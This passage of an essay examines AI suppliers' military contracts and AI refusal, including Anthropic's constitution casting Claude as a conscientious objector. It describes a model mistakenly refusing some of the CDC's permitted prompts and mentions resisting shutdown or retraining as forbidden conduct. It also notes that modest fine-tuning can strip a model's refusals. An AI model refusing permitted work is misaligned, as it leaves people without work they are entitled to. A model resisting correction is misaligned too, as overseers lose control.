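Within a day of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for any lawful purpose, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit adds little to the existing rules, because the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and the department can rewrite the directive. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud and that it would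 keep control of its safety filters. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in the cloud, so the cloud requirement may restrict autonomous weapons more than the legal wording does.

xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard without public objection. Google reportedly followed in April, with wording that its systems are not meant for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but with no right to veto lawful operations.

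Anthropic had also been willing to disclaim a veto. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* quotes a sworn statement by its head of policy, Sarah Heck, that the company had offered a clause saying its licence gave it no right to control or veto the department's lawful operational decisions. The companies differed on whether a supplier could exclude a whole category of lawful use in advance.

### A model that refuses as a soldier might

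A company refuses during contract talks, whereas a model could refuse when someone gives it a task. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, which explains how Claude should behave and why, and uses it in training. In the January 2026 version, the company observes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. Advanced AI could do that work instead, removing this check on their power.

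Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that people need to concentrate power illegitimately. Just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", Claude should refuse to help them, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude may also act as a conscientious objector and decline other work that it judges seriously wrong. But it must do so openly, and must not lie, sabotage the task or resist being shut down or retrained.

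This is the closest any leading laboratory has come to giving a machine the soldier's duty to refuse. It is aimed mainly at coups and repression, and it does not absolutely ban work for autonomous weapons. Anthropic says the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it applies to Claude Gov.

### Unelected, replaceable and sometimes wrong

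Critics object that Anthropic, an unelected company, should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. In America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the attorney Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to it becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

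The officers who let villagers go home in 1956 were also unelected, and few people wish they had obeyed. But they refused one criminal order whose victims they could see, while a chief executive who sets terms for every future operation has much more power and knows much less about each case. The objection is therefore strong against a company that could switch off its software in the middle of a battle, but weak against one that states its terms beforehand and offers to help the customer move to another supplier, as Amodei repeatedly did.

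A legislature would be a better source of such limits. Some members of Congress have called on it to set rules for the Pentagon's use of AI or autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Until it does, limits must come from either the Pentagon's own policy or whatever terms suppliers can negotiate.

A supplier has little leverage, because a state can buy from another. By September, 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. One supplier's refusal can delay a project and start a public argument, but it will not keep autonomous weapons from an army with other willing suppliers. If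 all the leading laboratories held to the same limit, the Pentagon would have to settle for weaker models or build its own, but Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic gives the others a reason not to do so.

A model can also refuse by mistake. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar mistake during an attack could get soldiers killed. The appeals judges worried about this, and one of them, Neomi Rao, called such models "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model can also fail to refuse when it should. It usually has only the information that the user and the connected sensors provide, so someone who describes protesters as armed insurgents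 may get its help.

Armies could reduce the danger of mistaken refusals by testing models on realistic cases before using them, and by publishing or at least recording which tasks each model declines. When a model declines a task during an operation, the software should immediately return the decision to a person and give the reason. She can then carry on without the model, but she has been warned, and an investigator can see that she overrode the refusal. This would work much like Arkin's governor, except that a language model could also object to something nobody had written a rule about.

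An army that did not want such an arrangement could remove it. Engineers who hold a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can remove most of its refusals with modest further training. The army could also choose a model whose maker never trained it to refuse. The commander at Kafr Qasim would have had to replace his reluctant officers one by one, but a defence ministry can replace a model everywhere it is used with a single update.
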